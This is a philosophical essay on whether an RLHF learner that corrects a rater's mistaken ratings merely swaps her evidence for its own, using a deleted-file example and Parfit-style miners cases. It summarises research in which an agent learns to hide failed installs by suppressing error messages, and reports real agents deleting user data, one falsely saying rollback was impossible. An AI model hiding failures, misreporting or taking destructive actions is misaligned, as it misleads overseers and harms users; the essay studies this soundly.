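# Whether correcting feedback toward the facts only replaces the rater's evidence with the learner's

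## Mistaken ratings and three standards for judging them

Learning from human feedback trains an AI system by having people judge what it does and shifting it toward behaviour they judge well. Developers have used the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude. The person who judges is the rater, and the system that infers from her judgments what is good is the learner. Even a careful and well-meaning rater reacts to what she thinks happened, and sometimes she is mistaken. A learner with other information may then try to correct her rating by replacing it with the one she would supposedly have given had she known better. It is unclear whether this brings the rating closer to the facts or only closer to the learner's own view of them. The question is also a philosophical one, and philosophers have written about acts and emotions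 that rest on false beliefs.

### How a rating trains a learner

In a simple version of RLHF, the rater sees two episodes of behaviour and picks the one she prefers, without scoring either. The learner treats her picks as noisy evidence of the episodes' worth and assumes that she picks the better one more reliably when the two differ more in worth. In the usual model, she picks the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the worth of the first minus the worth of the second, and β sets how closely her choices follow the difference. This function is invertible, so from enough picks the learner can recover d for every pair, and therefore the worth of every episode up to a constant that doesn't affect which is best. Training then favours the behaviour with the highest inferred worth. If raters give scores instead, the learner can fit them directly.

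The derivation holds only if the rater sees the whole episode. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the case where she sees only part of it. Their rater receives some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and chooses by the expected value under that belief. A learner that treats her choices as judgments of the actual episode instead infers how good the episode looks to her. If each episode always produces the same observations, the system the learner rates best is the one whose behaviour looks best to her, whatever its actual value.

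In two toy examples, the rater errs in opposite directions. In the first, an agent has to install graphics software from a command line, and the rater reads only the log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. When the log has no message about a package, the rater cannot tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the failure. If she thinks hiding is unlikely enough, the agent learns to hide failures. Lang and colleagues calculated the credence at which the agent's behaviour should switch, and in their experiments it switched there. In the second example, the log shows no message when an installation succeeds, and the rater suspects that a missing message means failure. The agent then learns to print long logs that she would rather not read, because otherwise she would mark down successful work.

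A rating based on a false belief can still be good evidence of what the rater values. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was grasping the ball and rewarded it. Their praise correctly showed that they liked grasping, but the learner was trained as if they had praised what the hand actually did. Lang and Forré propose assigning the feedback to the behaviour the rater believed she saw.

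### The deleted file

Ana rates an AI agent that works on her files. The agent deletes one of them, and she thinks it was the only copy. If a backup exists she would score the deletion +1; if none does, −4. She is not certain either way, so her score is an average of the two, weighted by her credence p in a backup (the probability that she gives to there being one):

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4

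Her credence is 0.1, and she gives a rating of −3.5. This rating is an expected worth under her belief, the form that Lang and colleagues use for all feedback on partly hidden behaviour.

The learner that will use her score has a backup log, and on the strength of it holds p = 0.95. Put into Ana's rule, that credence gives +0.75. Her rule crosses zero at p = 0.8, where approval starts, so the two numbers differ in more than degree. Ana disapproves of the deletion, and the learner, working entirely from Ana's values, arrives at approval. (It has to know her rule and her credence to do this, which is a lot to know.)

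The source of Ana's doubt is still unclear. She may have no idea how anyone backs up the machine, or she may know something relevant that the log leaves out, such as a backup that failed last week. She types −3.5 in either case.

Suppose the backup exists. A learner that treats −3.5 as Ana's rating of deleting a file that has a copy elsewhere concludes that she strongly objects to such deletions, when she would welcome them. Lang and colleagues call the true worth minus the apparent worth an underestimation error, and here it is 1 − (−3.5) = 4.5. After enough ratings like this one, the agent stops clearing out duplicates or sends Ana excessive proof that the copies exist. If there is no backup, −3.5 is half a point too mild and the learner draws roughly the right lesson, but it can't tell from the rating alone which case it is in.

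Similar things have happened outside toy examples. In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted data from a live database that Jason Lemkin was working with. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin then recovered the data manually. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described how an agent running on Claude had deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus when its job was to renumber pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that the files later came back through Dropbox. If either man had scored the agent before the recovery, he could easily have scored it for a permanent loss. Their cases are messier than Ana's, where the score depends only on whether the data still exist. A backup would hardly have made either deletion worth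 +1, since the agents had also done what nobody wanted them to do.

### Fact-relative, evidence-relative and belief-relative

Ana's −3.5 looks mistaken by one standard and quite reasonable by another. Derek Parfit gives us terms for this difference in the seventh chapter of *On What Matters* (2011), where he distinguishes senses in which an act can be wrong. The Philosophers' Magazine quotes his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong if our beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true.

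*Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011) summarises Parfit's illustrations, which all concern a doctor. In one, the doctor believes without justification that a treatment will save the patient, but it is sure to kill her, and does. He acted rightly relative to his beliefs, but wrongly relative to his evidence and to the facts. In another, he has every reason to expect a cure, but the patient dies, so he acted wrongly only relative to the facts. In a third, he means to kill the patient, despite all the evidence that the treatment is beneficial, and the patient recovers. There are six such cases, and together they cover every way the three verdicts of right or wrong can disagree.

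If the backup exists, Ana resembles one of the first two doctors, depending on whether her own evidence supports her credence of 0.1. If it does, she is like the doctor who had every reason to expect a cure. If the credence is a hunch that her evidence doesn't support, she is like the doctor who should have known better.

Her uncertainty is a problem for the definitions, because they work by supposing the person's beliefs true, and it is unclear what that would mean for a credence of 0.1. One could round it down to a belief that there is no backup, but then the belief-relative score is −4 and her actual −3.5 is too lenient even relative to her own beliefs. That seems wrong. Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, finds the same fault using one of Parfit's own examples. Floodwater threatens a hundred miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody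 knows which. Flooding the empty shaft saves everyone, flooding the other kills everyone, and flooding both is certain to save ninety. A responsible rescuer would flood both. Yet the rescuers' beliefs are already true, and given the facts the best act is certainly to flood only one shaft. So supposing their beliefs true does not identify the act they should choose given those beliefs.

Weighting each outcome by its probability does recover it, because this compares ninety lives saved for certain with an average of fifty. Parfit turns to a test of this kind, in which the right act is the one with the expectably best results. Ana's rule already includes this weighting, so her belief-relative score is 5p − 4 with p set to her actual credence. An evidence-relative score uses the same formula with p set to the credence that someone's evidence supports.

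It matters whose evidence that is. The Philosophers' Magazine considers replacing Parfit's several senses of "wrong" with one sense and a list of questions: would the act be wrong given all the facts, given what she believes, given the evidence available to her, or given what we know even if she does not? The last of these is the learner's question about Ana. The magazine ends up sceptical of this approach because, it argues, a limited set of facts never fixes a verdict by itself. For instance, a promise binds only if the promiser made it freely, which is a further fact. Ana's case avoids this objection by stipulation, since her rule already contains a score for each of the two complete situations and the evidence only determines how much weight each one gets.

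| Standard | Credence in a backup | Score for the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-relative, if a backup exists | none needed | +1 |
| Fact-relative, if no backup exists | none needed | −4 |
| Belief-relative, for Ana | 0.1 | −3.5 |
| Evidence-relative, for Ana, if her evidence supports her doubt | 0.1 | −3.5 |
| Evidence-relative, for Ana, if her evidence supports only even odds | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Evidence-relative, for the learner, if it reads the log correctly | 0.95 | +0.75 |

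The even odds are only an example, but they show that Ana could fall short of a standard that doesn't use the learner's log. There would then be something to correct in her rating even if the learner knew nothing she didn't.

### Fitting and warranted reactions

Parfit's senses apply primarily to acts, but the same distinctions apply to reactions to other people's acts, such as ratings. In *Encroachment on Emotion*, Fritz (2022) describes two people, Akari and Bashir, who are each angry because they believe a co-worker has wronged them. Akari is right, but Bashir has received misleading evidence and his co-worker has not wronged him.

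Akari's anger is fitting because it matches what its object is really like, much as a true belief matches the world. Bashir's anger is unfitting, but it does match the world as it appears from his evidence. Fritz calls such anger warranted, by analogy with a justified belief that happens to be false. Neither notion depends on whether the anger is useful, so someone who thinks anger never does any good can still see the difference between Akari and Bashir.

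Ana could be in any of these positions. If the backup exists but she has real evidence that it doesn't, her disapproval is warranted but unfitting, like Bashir's anger. Lemkin was arguably in the same position while the agent's statement about the rollback was the best information available. If the backup exists and Ana doubts it only on a hunch, her disapproval is neither fitting nor warranted. If the file is gone for good and she has only a hunch, her disapproval is fitting by luck, in the way that a guess can be true.

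Scores complicate this a little, because a reaction can have the right direction but the wrong size. In *The Subtleties of Fit*, Achs and Na'aman describe a woman who finds a colleague wearing the same clothes as she is and falls off her seat in surprise. Some surprise was fitting, but not that much. By this measure Ana's −3.5 never fits exactly, since the fitting score is either +1 or −4, depending on the facts.

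The point also affects how to define warrant. Achs and Na'aman call an attitude subjectively fitting, their term for warranted, if the person's evidence justifies her in taking it to be objectively fitting. Ana cannot meet that condition with −3.5, because she knows that the fitting score is one of two other numbers. The definition suits attitudes that one either has or lacks. Fritz's wording works better for a graded score, because −3.5 matches the world as presented to someone for whom the file is very probably lost.

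A remaining question is where disapproval should give way to approval. Fritz asks whether anger is warranted when a person's evidence supports a credence of 0.8 that her cousin has wronged her, and doubts that the probability of the wrong can settle this by itself. Ana's threshold for approval is also 0.8, because she stands to lose four points or gain one and so needs odds of four to one. If the file had mattered less to her, with a final loss at −1, her threshold would have been 0.5 on the same evidence.

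Fitting-attitude theories of value give a reason to care which standard a reaction meets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* explains that these theories account for evaluative facts through the reactions that things merit. A person is admirable because it is fitting to admire her, and an act is blameworthy because it is fitting to blame someone for it. If something like this is true, a learner can sensibly look to people's reactions to find out what is valuable, but only if those reactions are fitting. Anger like Bashir's reveals what evidence Bashir had and very little about the co-worker. The entry adds that the standard may vary with the property. Someone can be blameworthy without anybody knowing it, so blameworthiness depends on all the facts, whereas a claim's credibility seems to depend on the evidence available to the person judging it.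 It is disputed which kind of property a rating reports, but a learner that tries to correct Ana's feedback toward the facts is aiming at the first kind.

Yet the facts allow only two scores for the deletion. If the backup exists, the fitting score is +1, and the learner's +0.75 is a quarter of a point too low. If it doesn't exist, the fitting score is −4, and the learner's score is 4.75 points too high, while Ana's would have been off by only half a point. Since +0.75 is not the fact-relative score in either case, we still need to explain what standard the learner has corrected her toward.

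## The argument that a learner can only correct toward its own evidence

If the learner read the backup log correctly, its own evidence supports its score of +0.75. But one can argue that a learner trying to correct a rating toward the facts can only correct it toward its own evidence, and so only replaces the rater's evidence with its own. The argument for this substitution claim has four steps.

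1. To correct a rating for a mistake about what happened, a learner needs a view of what happened.
2. The learner's evidence fixes that view.
3. So the corrected rating is the one that the learner's evidence supports.
4. So "correct toward the facts" names no procedure beyond "correct toward my evidence".

In Ana's case, a learner can replace her 0.1 only if it has its own estimate about the backup. That estimate comes from the log and whatever else the learner has read, and it would still be 0.95 if someone had forged the log. If two learners have the same log, and one is instructed to correct toward the facts and the other toward its evidence, both return +0.75. The difference in wording therefore seems to have no effect on the result.

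Parfit makes a very similar point about action in a passage from *On What Matters* that Muñoz and Spencer quote in *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’*. If I believe that I must act in a certain way to save your life, I can't try to do what would in fact save you rather than what I believe would, because I believe that this act would in fact save you. Parfit writes that we cannot base our decisions on the facts "except by basing our decisions on what ...".

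Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss make a parallel argument about the norm that one should believe a proposition if and only if it is true. To apply the norm, a person must first settle whether the proposition is true, and by then she has already formed the belief she wanted help with. In *The No Guidance Argument*, Steglich-Petersen quotes their comparison of the norm to "an oracle that invariably tells you to figure out what to do yourself".

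### An adviser who knows more, but not everything

The strongest support for the argument comes from cases of advice. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) uses a version of the miners case with ten miners. The agent again doesn't know which shaft they are in, and she has enough sandbags to block only one. Blocking one shaft sends all the water into the other. If she blocks neither, both fill halfway and the lowest miner drowns.

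| Action | If the miners are in A | If the miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | All live | All drown |
| Block shaft B | All drown | All live |
| Block neither | One drowns | One drowns |

As with the hundred miners, she should take the safe option of blocking neither shaft, which saves nine for certain. An adviser who knew that the miners were in shaft A would tell her to block it, which is the fact-relative verdict. If all advisers were like him, we would naturally think that correction from better information is always correction toward the facts.

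Kolodny and MacFarlane then change what the adviser knows. Like the agent, he doesn't know where the miners are, but he knows more hydrology and can see that the water will hit shaft A harder. If both shafts stay open, the first rush of water will bring down a thick clay wall, which will seal off A and send the flood into B. If the agent sandbags A, the sandbags will eventually give way and half the water will go into each shaft. If she sandbags B, all the water will go into A.

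| Action | If the miners are in A | If the miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | One drowns | One drowns |
| Block shaft B | All drown | All live |
| Block neither | All live | All drown |

When the agent concludes that she ought to block neither shaft, the adviser can naturally reply, "No, you ought to block shaft A", because that is now the way to save nine for certain. His "ought" is relative to his own evidence, which goes further than hers but still leaves out the most important fact, which shaft the miners are in. It is not relative to all the facts, because given those, she should leave both shafts open if the miners are in A and block B if they are in B. It is not relative to her evidence either, because that supports blocking neither.

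Kolodny and MacFarlane, who study the logic of "if" and "ought", use the case to show that two senses of "ought", an objective and a subjective one, are too few. More cases like this one would require more and more senses, which they call, in Frank Jackson's phrase, an "annoying profusion of oughts". The case also fits the learner well. The learner has a log that Ana lacks, but it has not seen the backup. It even has enough evidence to rule out +0.75 as the fact-relative score, just as the adviser has enough to rule out blocking A as the best choice given all the facts.

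Most real advisers know more than the person they advise, but not everything. The philosopher Peter Graham has argued that wrongness depends on all the facts, partly because a fully informed bystander would tell an agent that she ought to do what is objectively best. Chappell (2021), in *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?*, answers that we are just as happy to let a moderately informed bystander say "ought". That bystander recommends whatever has the higher expected value on evidence that is better than the agent's but still incomplete. So when someone better informed tells Ana that the deletion was fine, we can't infer from the wording that the remark is relative to the facts rather than to the speaker's evidence.

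### Guessing the fact-relative score

A learner might try to escape the argument by giving the score most likely to be the fact-relative one. At a credence of 0.95, that score is +1. The learner would then usually give the fact-relative score, which it would never do by giving +0.75.

G. E. Moore made a proposal of this kind about action in 1912. He held that whether an act is right depends on its actual results, so he had to explain how anyone could say what she ought to do. Kolodny and MacFarlane quote his answer that we may be justified in saying things we do not know to be true, and that are in fact false, if there is a strong probability that they are true. An agent can therefore say that she ought to do whatever is probably best in light of all the facts.

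Moore's proposal fails in the original miners case because it excludes the option the agent should take, which is to block neither shaft. She is certain that this is not the best choice in light of all the facts, so under the proposal she could never be justified in saying that she ought to do it. Each of the other two options has an even chance of being best and an even chance of drowning ten people.

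Kolodny and MacFarlane's other example raises the same problem without even odds or a third option. A driver on a country road comes to a blind intersection. Very probably no car is coming, so speeding through is very probably the best thing to do given all the facts. She still wouldn't be justified in saying that she ought to speed through. If she risked hitting a mud puddle instead of a car, she might be justified, although the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes would be the same. They adopt Allan Gibbard's diagnosis that fact-relative verdicts give only the ranking of the options, while someone who might be mistaken also needs to know how much worse one outcome is than another.

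Ana's rule is lopsided in the same way, with four points to lose and one to gain. Suppose the log were patchier and supported a credence of only 0.7. The most likely fact-relative score would still be +1, so a learner that guessed that score would approve of the deletion. A learner that used the expected score, 5 × 0.7 − 4 = −0.5, would disapprove. The two methods lead to opposite verdicts at every credence between 0.5 and 0.8. If the learner's credences are accurate, then out of a hundred deletions on evidence like this, about seventy are worth +1 and thirty are worth −4, for a total of about −50. Scoring each deletion at −0.5 gives that total, while scoring each at +1 overshoots it by about 150.

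At 0.95 guessing costs much less, but it still costs something. One common way to measure the cost is the squared error, the square of the gap between the score issued and the true one. A score of +1 is exactly right with probability 0.95 and five points off otherwise, so its expected squared error is 0.05 × 25 = 1.25. For +0.75 the expected squared error is

0.95 × 0.25² + 0.05 × 4.75² ≈ 1.19

The comparison depends on the error measure. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, explains that the best single forecast is the mean of the forecaster's probability distribution under squared error and the median under absolute error. The median here is +1, and under absolute error the guess has the lower error, 0.25 against 0.475. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and compared a statistician who knew how the price was generated with a pessimist who always forecast 0.05.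 The statistician did better on squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist did slightly better on absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Gneiting advises choosing the measure in advance or telling the forecaster which feature of the distribution to report.

A reason to ask for the mean rating is that the learner will later choose behaviour by its expected worth, so it should learn from scores that average out to the true ones, and guesses do not average out that way. (Someone who only wanted to know whether a particular file is safe might reasonably prefer the guess.) The learner should therefore give a score that it knows is wrong relative to the facts, just as the agent should block neither shaft.

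### What a correction aims at and what guides it

The argument seems right that the learner should issue the score its evidence supports, and that the obvious alternative is worse. But it doesn't follow that "toward the facts" means only "toward my evidence", because a learner may use its evidence to guide a correction that aims at the facts.

Chappell separates what a conscientious person ultimately cares about from what should settle her moral deliberation. What she cares about is objective and comes in degrees, such as how many miners live. Her evidence should settle her deliberation because following it gives her the best prospect of getting more of what she cares about. An agent who blocks neither shaft is trying to save miners, not to match her evidence, and she uses her evidence to do it. In the same way, a learner can aim to get as close as possible to the score that fits the deletion,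 with the log as its guide. Because this learner cares about distance, it has a reason to issue +0.75, whereas one that cared only about hitting the fact-relative score exactly would have to guess.

Steglich-Petersen makes a related reply to Glüer and Wikforss. He grants that once a person has settled whether a proposition is true, the norm of believing what is true gives her no further guidance. But he argues that the norm has already guided her by leading her to ask whether the proposition was true. If she had thought that one should believe whatever is pleasant to believe, she would have asked whether the proposition was pleasant to believe, and might have ended up with a different belief. Likewise, a learner that corrected Ana's rating toward whatever score would please her would have no reason to open the backup log.

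This reply shows that the instruction to correct toward the facts has some content. It doesn't yet distinguish that instruction from the closest alternative, correcting toward the learner's own evidence, because a learner following either one will open the log. To tell them apart, we have to look beyond the moment when the learner calculates its score.

Suppose the learner issues +0.75, and the next day Ana tries to restore the file and finds that there was never a backup. The correction was 4.75 points too high, and the learner should withdraw it as a mistake. If the learner had aimed only to match the previous day's evidence, it would have succeeded, and the new score would not show that the old one was wrong. Kolodny and MacFarlane raise a similar problem for the idea that each speaker's "ought" is relative to that speaker's own evidence. On that view, the agent and her adviser disagree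 no more than someone in Miami who says "It is warm here" disagrees with someone in Anchorage who says "It isn't warm here". Yet the adviser's "No" is appropriate. Ana and the learner also seem to disagree about the deletion, and they can disagree only if both scores are meant to match the same thing.

The learner's aim also affects whether more evidence is worth having. Suppose the learner could run a second check for the backup, independent of the log, that gives the right answer nine times in ten whether or not the backup exists. If the learner only wants a score that matches its evidence, it has no reason to run the check, because it can match its score to its evidence either way. If it wants its score to be close to the facts, it can calculate that the check would lower its expected squared error from 1.19 to about 0.89. A negative result would lower its credence to about 0.68 and its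 score to −0.61, so the check could change its approval to disapproval.

Chappell argues against Graham that someone whose ultimate aim was to avoid acting wrongly could achieve it by becoming so incompetent that morality required very little of her. No conscientious person would want that, so avoiding wrongdoing can't be a conscientious person's ultimate aim. By the same reasoning, a learner whose ultimate aim was to match its own evidence could do just as well by throwing its evidence away.

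Finally, we need the facts to rank two bodies of evidence. By the learner's credence, its own score has an expected squared error of 1.19 and Ana's −3.5 has one of 19.25. By Ana's credence of 0.1, hers has 2.25 and the learner's has 20.31. Each expects their own score to be much more accurate, because anyone who reports the mean of their own distribution expects a lower squared error from it than from any other score. A learner's expectation that its correction is an improvement is therefore very weak evidence that it is one. Whether it is one depends on whether the backup exists. If it does, the learner's score is much closer to the correct one, and if it doesn't, Ana's is.

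One may still doubt that someone can follow a fact when all she has is evidence of it. In *Guided by the Truth*, Whiting discusses a version of this doubt from Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way. They argue that a person who infers from wet streets that it is raining believes it because of the streets, not because of the rain, so she cannot be responding to the truth of her belief when she believes permissibly. Whiting replies with the case of Marcie, who gives Sherman life-saving medication because his symptoms show conclusively that he needs it. Sherman's need makes it right to treat him, and the symptoms only indicate that need. Still, Marcie seems to act permissibly in the full sense, and not just by luck. Whiting thinks it is enough that a person responds to the evidence as evidence of the relevant fact.

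He takes no side on whether "ought" depends on the facts or on the agent's perspective, and his reply is useful either way. The reply also puts a condition on the learner. The learner is following the facts in Whiting's sense if it raises Ana's score because the log is a sign of a backup, and would stop on learning that the log was unreliable, but not if it raises scores whenever it finds a file with "backup" in the name.

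### Whether the learner knows what its evidence supports

The argument also assumes that a learner can consult its evidence when the facts are out of reach. Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity Without Cartesian Privilege*, doubts that people can always do this. She calls a condition transparent if one is always in a position to know whether one is in it, and she argues that no condition is transparent. Part of her case comes from Timothy Williamson. A person who only just feels cold is in nearly the same state as one who doesn't, and our dispositions to judge this are too coarse to separate the two. Even if the first person correctly believes she feels cold, she could so easily have been wrong that she doesn't know it. Srinivasan thinks the same holds for questions such as how probable something is on one's evidence, and adds that she often can't answer these however hard she reflects.

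A common reason for preferring evidence-relative norms to fact-relative ones is that we can't always tell what fact-relative norms require. On Srinivasan's view, that is true of every norm, which weakens the reason.

The learner can also go wrong in moving from its evidence to its view. Suppose half the entries in the log come from a backup run that aborted, so the log supports a credence of only 0.6, but the learner misreads it and holds 0.95. The evidence-relative score is now 5 × 0.6 − 4 = −1, but the learner still issues +0.75. It has corrected Ana's rating toward its own belief, which neither the facts nor its evidence supports. The substitution claim is therefore too generous to a learner that can misread its evidence.

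"Correct toward my evidence" may even be harder to follow than "correct toward the facts". The learner could open the backup drive to find out whether a copy exists, but it has nowhere to look up whether a log supports 0.95 or 0.9. Srinivasan says similarly that if the psychologists who distrust introspection are right, people often know their surroundings better than their own minds, and which norms are easier to follow becomes an empirical question.

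She also argues that a norm can guide people even if they can't always follow it. For example, a host can use the norm of setting one more place at Passover than there will be guests, even though a surprise guest may turn up. In her more extreme example, the norm is that a person should buy a Ferrari today if and only if her lottery ticket will win tomorrow. The person can't know whether it will win, but it probably won't, so she can try to comply by not buying the car.

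In the Ferrari case she complies by doing what the norm probably requires, but the same method could get someone killed at the blind intersection. Srinivasan thinks that when we can't apply a norm directly, the norm we follow in its place must be related to it in some non-arbitrary way, and she leaves open what the relation is. There is a good candidate in Ana's rating, where the learner weights each of the two fact-relative scores by its probability and adds them up. Its score therefore depends on both of those scores and on how far apart they are.

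### The new miners puzzle

In the cases so far, the agent cannot know the fact-relative verdict. Muñoz and Spencer argue that even an agent who does know it should not always follow it.

Muñoz and Spencer use the version with a hundred miners, who are in fact in shaft A. The old lesson of the case is that the agent should block neither shaft, even though she knows that this is objectively wrong. Many philosophers accept this and keep a weaker principle, which Muñoz and Spencer call Positive Link: if an agent knows that she objectively ought to do something, then she subjectively ought to do it, that is, relative to her limited information.

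Their puzzle comes from adding the principle that if you ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, then you ought to do the other. For example, someone who ought to go to Paris ought to go to France. The agent knows that she objectively ought to block shaft A or objectively ought to block shaft B, and blocking either entails blocking a shaft. So she knows that she objectively ought to block a shaft. She can do that, but she shouldn't, because she would have to pick one at random. Muñoz and Spencer conclude that Positive Link is false. Similarly, an adviser who knows that the agent ought to block a shaft, but not which one, should not tell her to block a shaft.

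They also use the puzzle against Parfit's remark about basing decisions on the facts. When deciding whether to block a shaft, the agent can try to do what she objectively ought to do rather than what she subjectively ought to do. She knows that the two differ, and she should disregard the objective one.

The file case has the same structure. The fitting score is +1 or −4, depending on whether the backup exists, so by the entailment principle the learner knows that it objectively ought to issue one of those two scores. It can easily do so, but this is a bad idea because, at a credence of 0.5, either score has an expected squared error of 12.5, twice that of the −1.5 that Ana's rule yields.

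Chappell replies by rejecting the entailment principle. In his view, whether the agent objectively ought to block a shaft depends on which shaft she would block. If she would block the empty one, her blocking a shaft would kill everybody, so it can't be true that she ought to. He suggests asking an all-knowing, benevolent adviser, "Should I block a shaft?" The adviser would say no if the agent was going to choose the wrong one. Since she doesn't know whether she would choose the right shaft, she doesn't know that she objectively ought to block one, and the puzzle no longer threatens Positive Link.

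Muñoz and Spencer agree that a bare "yes" would be bad advice. But they hold that an all-knowing adviser would recommend blocking shaft A, and so would recommend blocking a shaft. Chappell suspects the dispute is largely about terminology, which seems right for the purpose of correcting ratings. Both sides think the agent should leave the shafts open, and both explain this by how good or bad the possible outcomes are.

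Muñoz and Spencer base their own explanation on a contrasting case. An avalanche has trapped a hundred climbers in one of two caves, and the leader of a rescue team has to choose which cave to search first and whether to send snowmobiles. She can only guess at the cave, and fifty climbers will die if she guesses wrong. Sending snowmobiles will save ten lives on the way down, whichever cave the team searches first. She should send them, and she can know this without knowing where the climbers are. The difference is that snowmobiles improve the outcome either way, whereas blocking a shaft does not. Muñoz and Spencer conclude that the authority we give to objective "oughts" really belongs to the objective values behind them.

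Some corrections are like the snowmobile example. Suppose Ana thought that the agent had deleted two such files and doubled her score to −7, though anyone can see that it deleted only one. The learner can halve the score to −3.5 and leave her doubts about the backup as they are. If no backup exists, the error falls from 3 points to 0.5, and if one does, from 8 to 4.5. The learner has used its evidence about the number of files, which Ana would accept at once, and has not replaced her view of the backup with its own.

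### Which premises survive

To correct a rating, a learner needs a view of the facts, but only of the facts it is correcting for. If it reads its evidence correctly, the evidence determines that view, and the best it can do without more evidence is to issue the score that its evidence supports. It doesn't follow that the learner can only correct toward its own evidence. Two learners with the same log, one aiming at the facts and the other at its own evidence, will agree on a score of +0.75 but disagree about whether to look further and whether they have made a mistake.

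Without that step, the argument is no longer an objection to correction itself. Ana's −3.5 also came from her evidence, or from a hunch, so it has no better claim than +0.75 to be the fact-relative score. An objection to the learner's correction also needs the premise that the learner's evidence is no better than Ana's.

In the hydrology case, nobody would want the adviser to keep quiet just because he doesn't know where the miners are. Without his advice, the agent would leave both shafts open, risking ten lives while believing that nine were safe. But he appears to know everything she knows, and some hydrology as well. The learner can't assume it knows everything Ana knows, because she may remember a failed backup that was never logged.

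## Choosing the standard a corrected reaction should meet

Suppose the learner tells Ana that her disapproval of the deletion is mistaken. If the backup exists, the learner seems to be right, because Ana marked down a deletion that was worth +1 by her own rule. But Ana may reply that she had good reason to think the file was gone, so disapproval was the right reaction for someone in her position. It isn't obvious whether her reply contradicts the learner or answers a different question. That depends on what makes a reaction mistaken, and philosophers have worked out the options mainly for acts, in a long dispute about the word "ought".

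### Objectivism and blameless mistakes

Objectivists such as G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson hold that what a person ought to do depends on the facts, whatever she believes or has evidence for. Graham gives a qualified defence of this view about moral wrongness in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. In his main example, Gomez is looking for her wallet, and Chen can help by switching on the light. All of Chen's evidence indicates that the switch only works the light, but flipping it would also set off a bomb that would kill twenty innocent people. An objectivist says that it would be wrong for Chen to flip the switch.

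Graham separates wrongness from blame, which makes this less harsh than it sounds. Someone who takes a stranger's jacket because it is identical to her own violates the owner's rights, but if she could not have known, indignation at her would be out of place. Objectivists think such blameless wrongdoing is everywhere. They can even say that Chen would deserve blame for leaving the switch alone, since as far as she can tell she would be refusing to do a favour that has no downside.

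If we treat reactions in the same way, the learner can call Ana's disapproval mistaken without accusing her of carelessness. By the same standard, if there is no backup, a rater who approved after carefully reading a convincing log would also be mistaken, though not at fault.

Critics object that a person who is uncertain of the facts cannot use an objectivist standard. Graham answers with the example of a purely selfish person who comes to accept hedonism, the theory that a person's well-being depends on her pleasures and pains. She can rank the possible outcomes by pleasure and pain, then use a reasonable decision theory to choose among her options. She has then used hedonism despite her uncertainty, even though her evidence is not part of the theory. Ana can use her rule for scoring the deletion in the same way.

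### Jackson's three drugs

Frank Jackson's drug example is a harder case for objectivism. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

Jill should clearly give drug A. But objectivism implies that she ought to give the cure, which is either B or C. The usual reply is that she would be to blame for giving B or C, even though she ought to give one of them. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, objects that this does not explain how she could be guided to give A. Rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do, and Jill knows that A is not what she objectively ought to give. So a rational objectivist in her place would have to intend not to give A, and accept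 an even chance of killing John for an even chance of clearing up his skin.

An objectivist could reply that Jill, like Graham's selfish hedonist, can weigh the outcomes by their probabilities and choose drug A. But then she deliberately does what she believes she ought not to do, and the objectivist has to accept that this can be rational. Whether that is a serious problem depends on how closely one thinks "I ought to" is tied to deciding.

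Perspectivists keep the tie and make "ought" depend on the agent's epistemic position. H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross are usually read as appealing to the agent's beliefs. Kiesewetter objects that she could then escape an obligation by not believing an inconvenient truth for which she has overwhelming evidence. Like Michael Zimmerman, he prefers to appeal to her evidence. Kiesewetter (2018) examines Zimmerman's account in *What kind of perspectivism?*. On that account, a person ought to take the option that is the best bet on her present evidence, given the values at stake. If the same holds for ratings, Ana's −3.5 is mistaken only if her evidence doesn't support her doubt.

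One could also say that both sides are right, because "ought" has an objective and a subjective sense. In the objective sense Jill ought to give the cure, and in the subjective sense she ought to give drug A. Graham and Kiesewetter both reply that a person deciding what to do asks a single question. Jill has to choose a drug, and she cannot work out which one from two answers in different senses.

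### The problem of advice

Perspectivism has trouble explaining advice from someone better informed. Suppose a colleague of Jill's knows that C is the cure. He will naturally tell her, "You ought to give C", and this seems to be the only good advice he could give. But if what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence she has at that moment, she ought to give A, and what he told her is false.

Prichard and Ross had a reply, which John Gibbons has revived. The colleague's statement is not yet true when he makes it, but it helps to become true by giving Jill new evidence. Gibbons compares it to telling a driver, "You want to go left at the light." Kiesewetter calls this a confession of failure. We can accept that the remark to the driver is not literally true, because people giving directions aren't trying to report what the driver already wants. But Jill asked what she ought to do, and her colleague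 seems to have answered her correctly.

Another reply is that the colleague means "ought" relative to his own evidence. His statement is then true, but it no longer answers Jill's question, and they don't disagree, just as the speakers in Miami and Anchorage didn't. Jill also has nothing to take back, even though she says he was right and she had been wrong about A.

The learner has the same problem with Ana. If the learner means that her evidence does not support disapproval, it may well be wrong, because she may remember last week's failed backup. If it means that the log does not support disapproval, she can agree and still keep her rating.

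### Evidence at the time of acting

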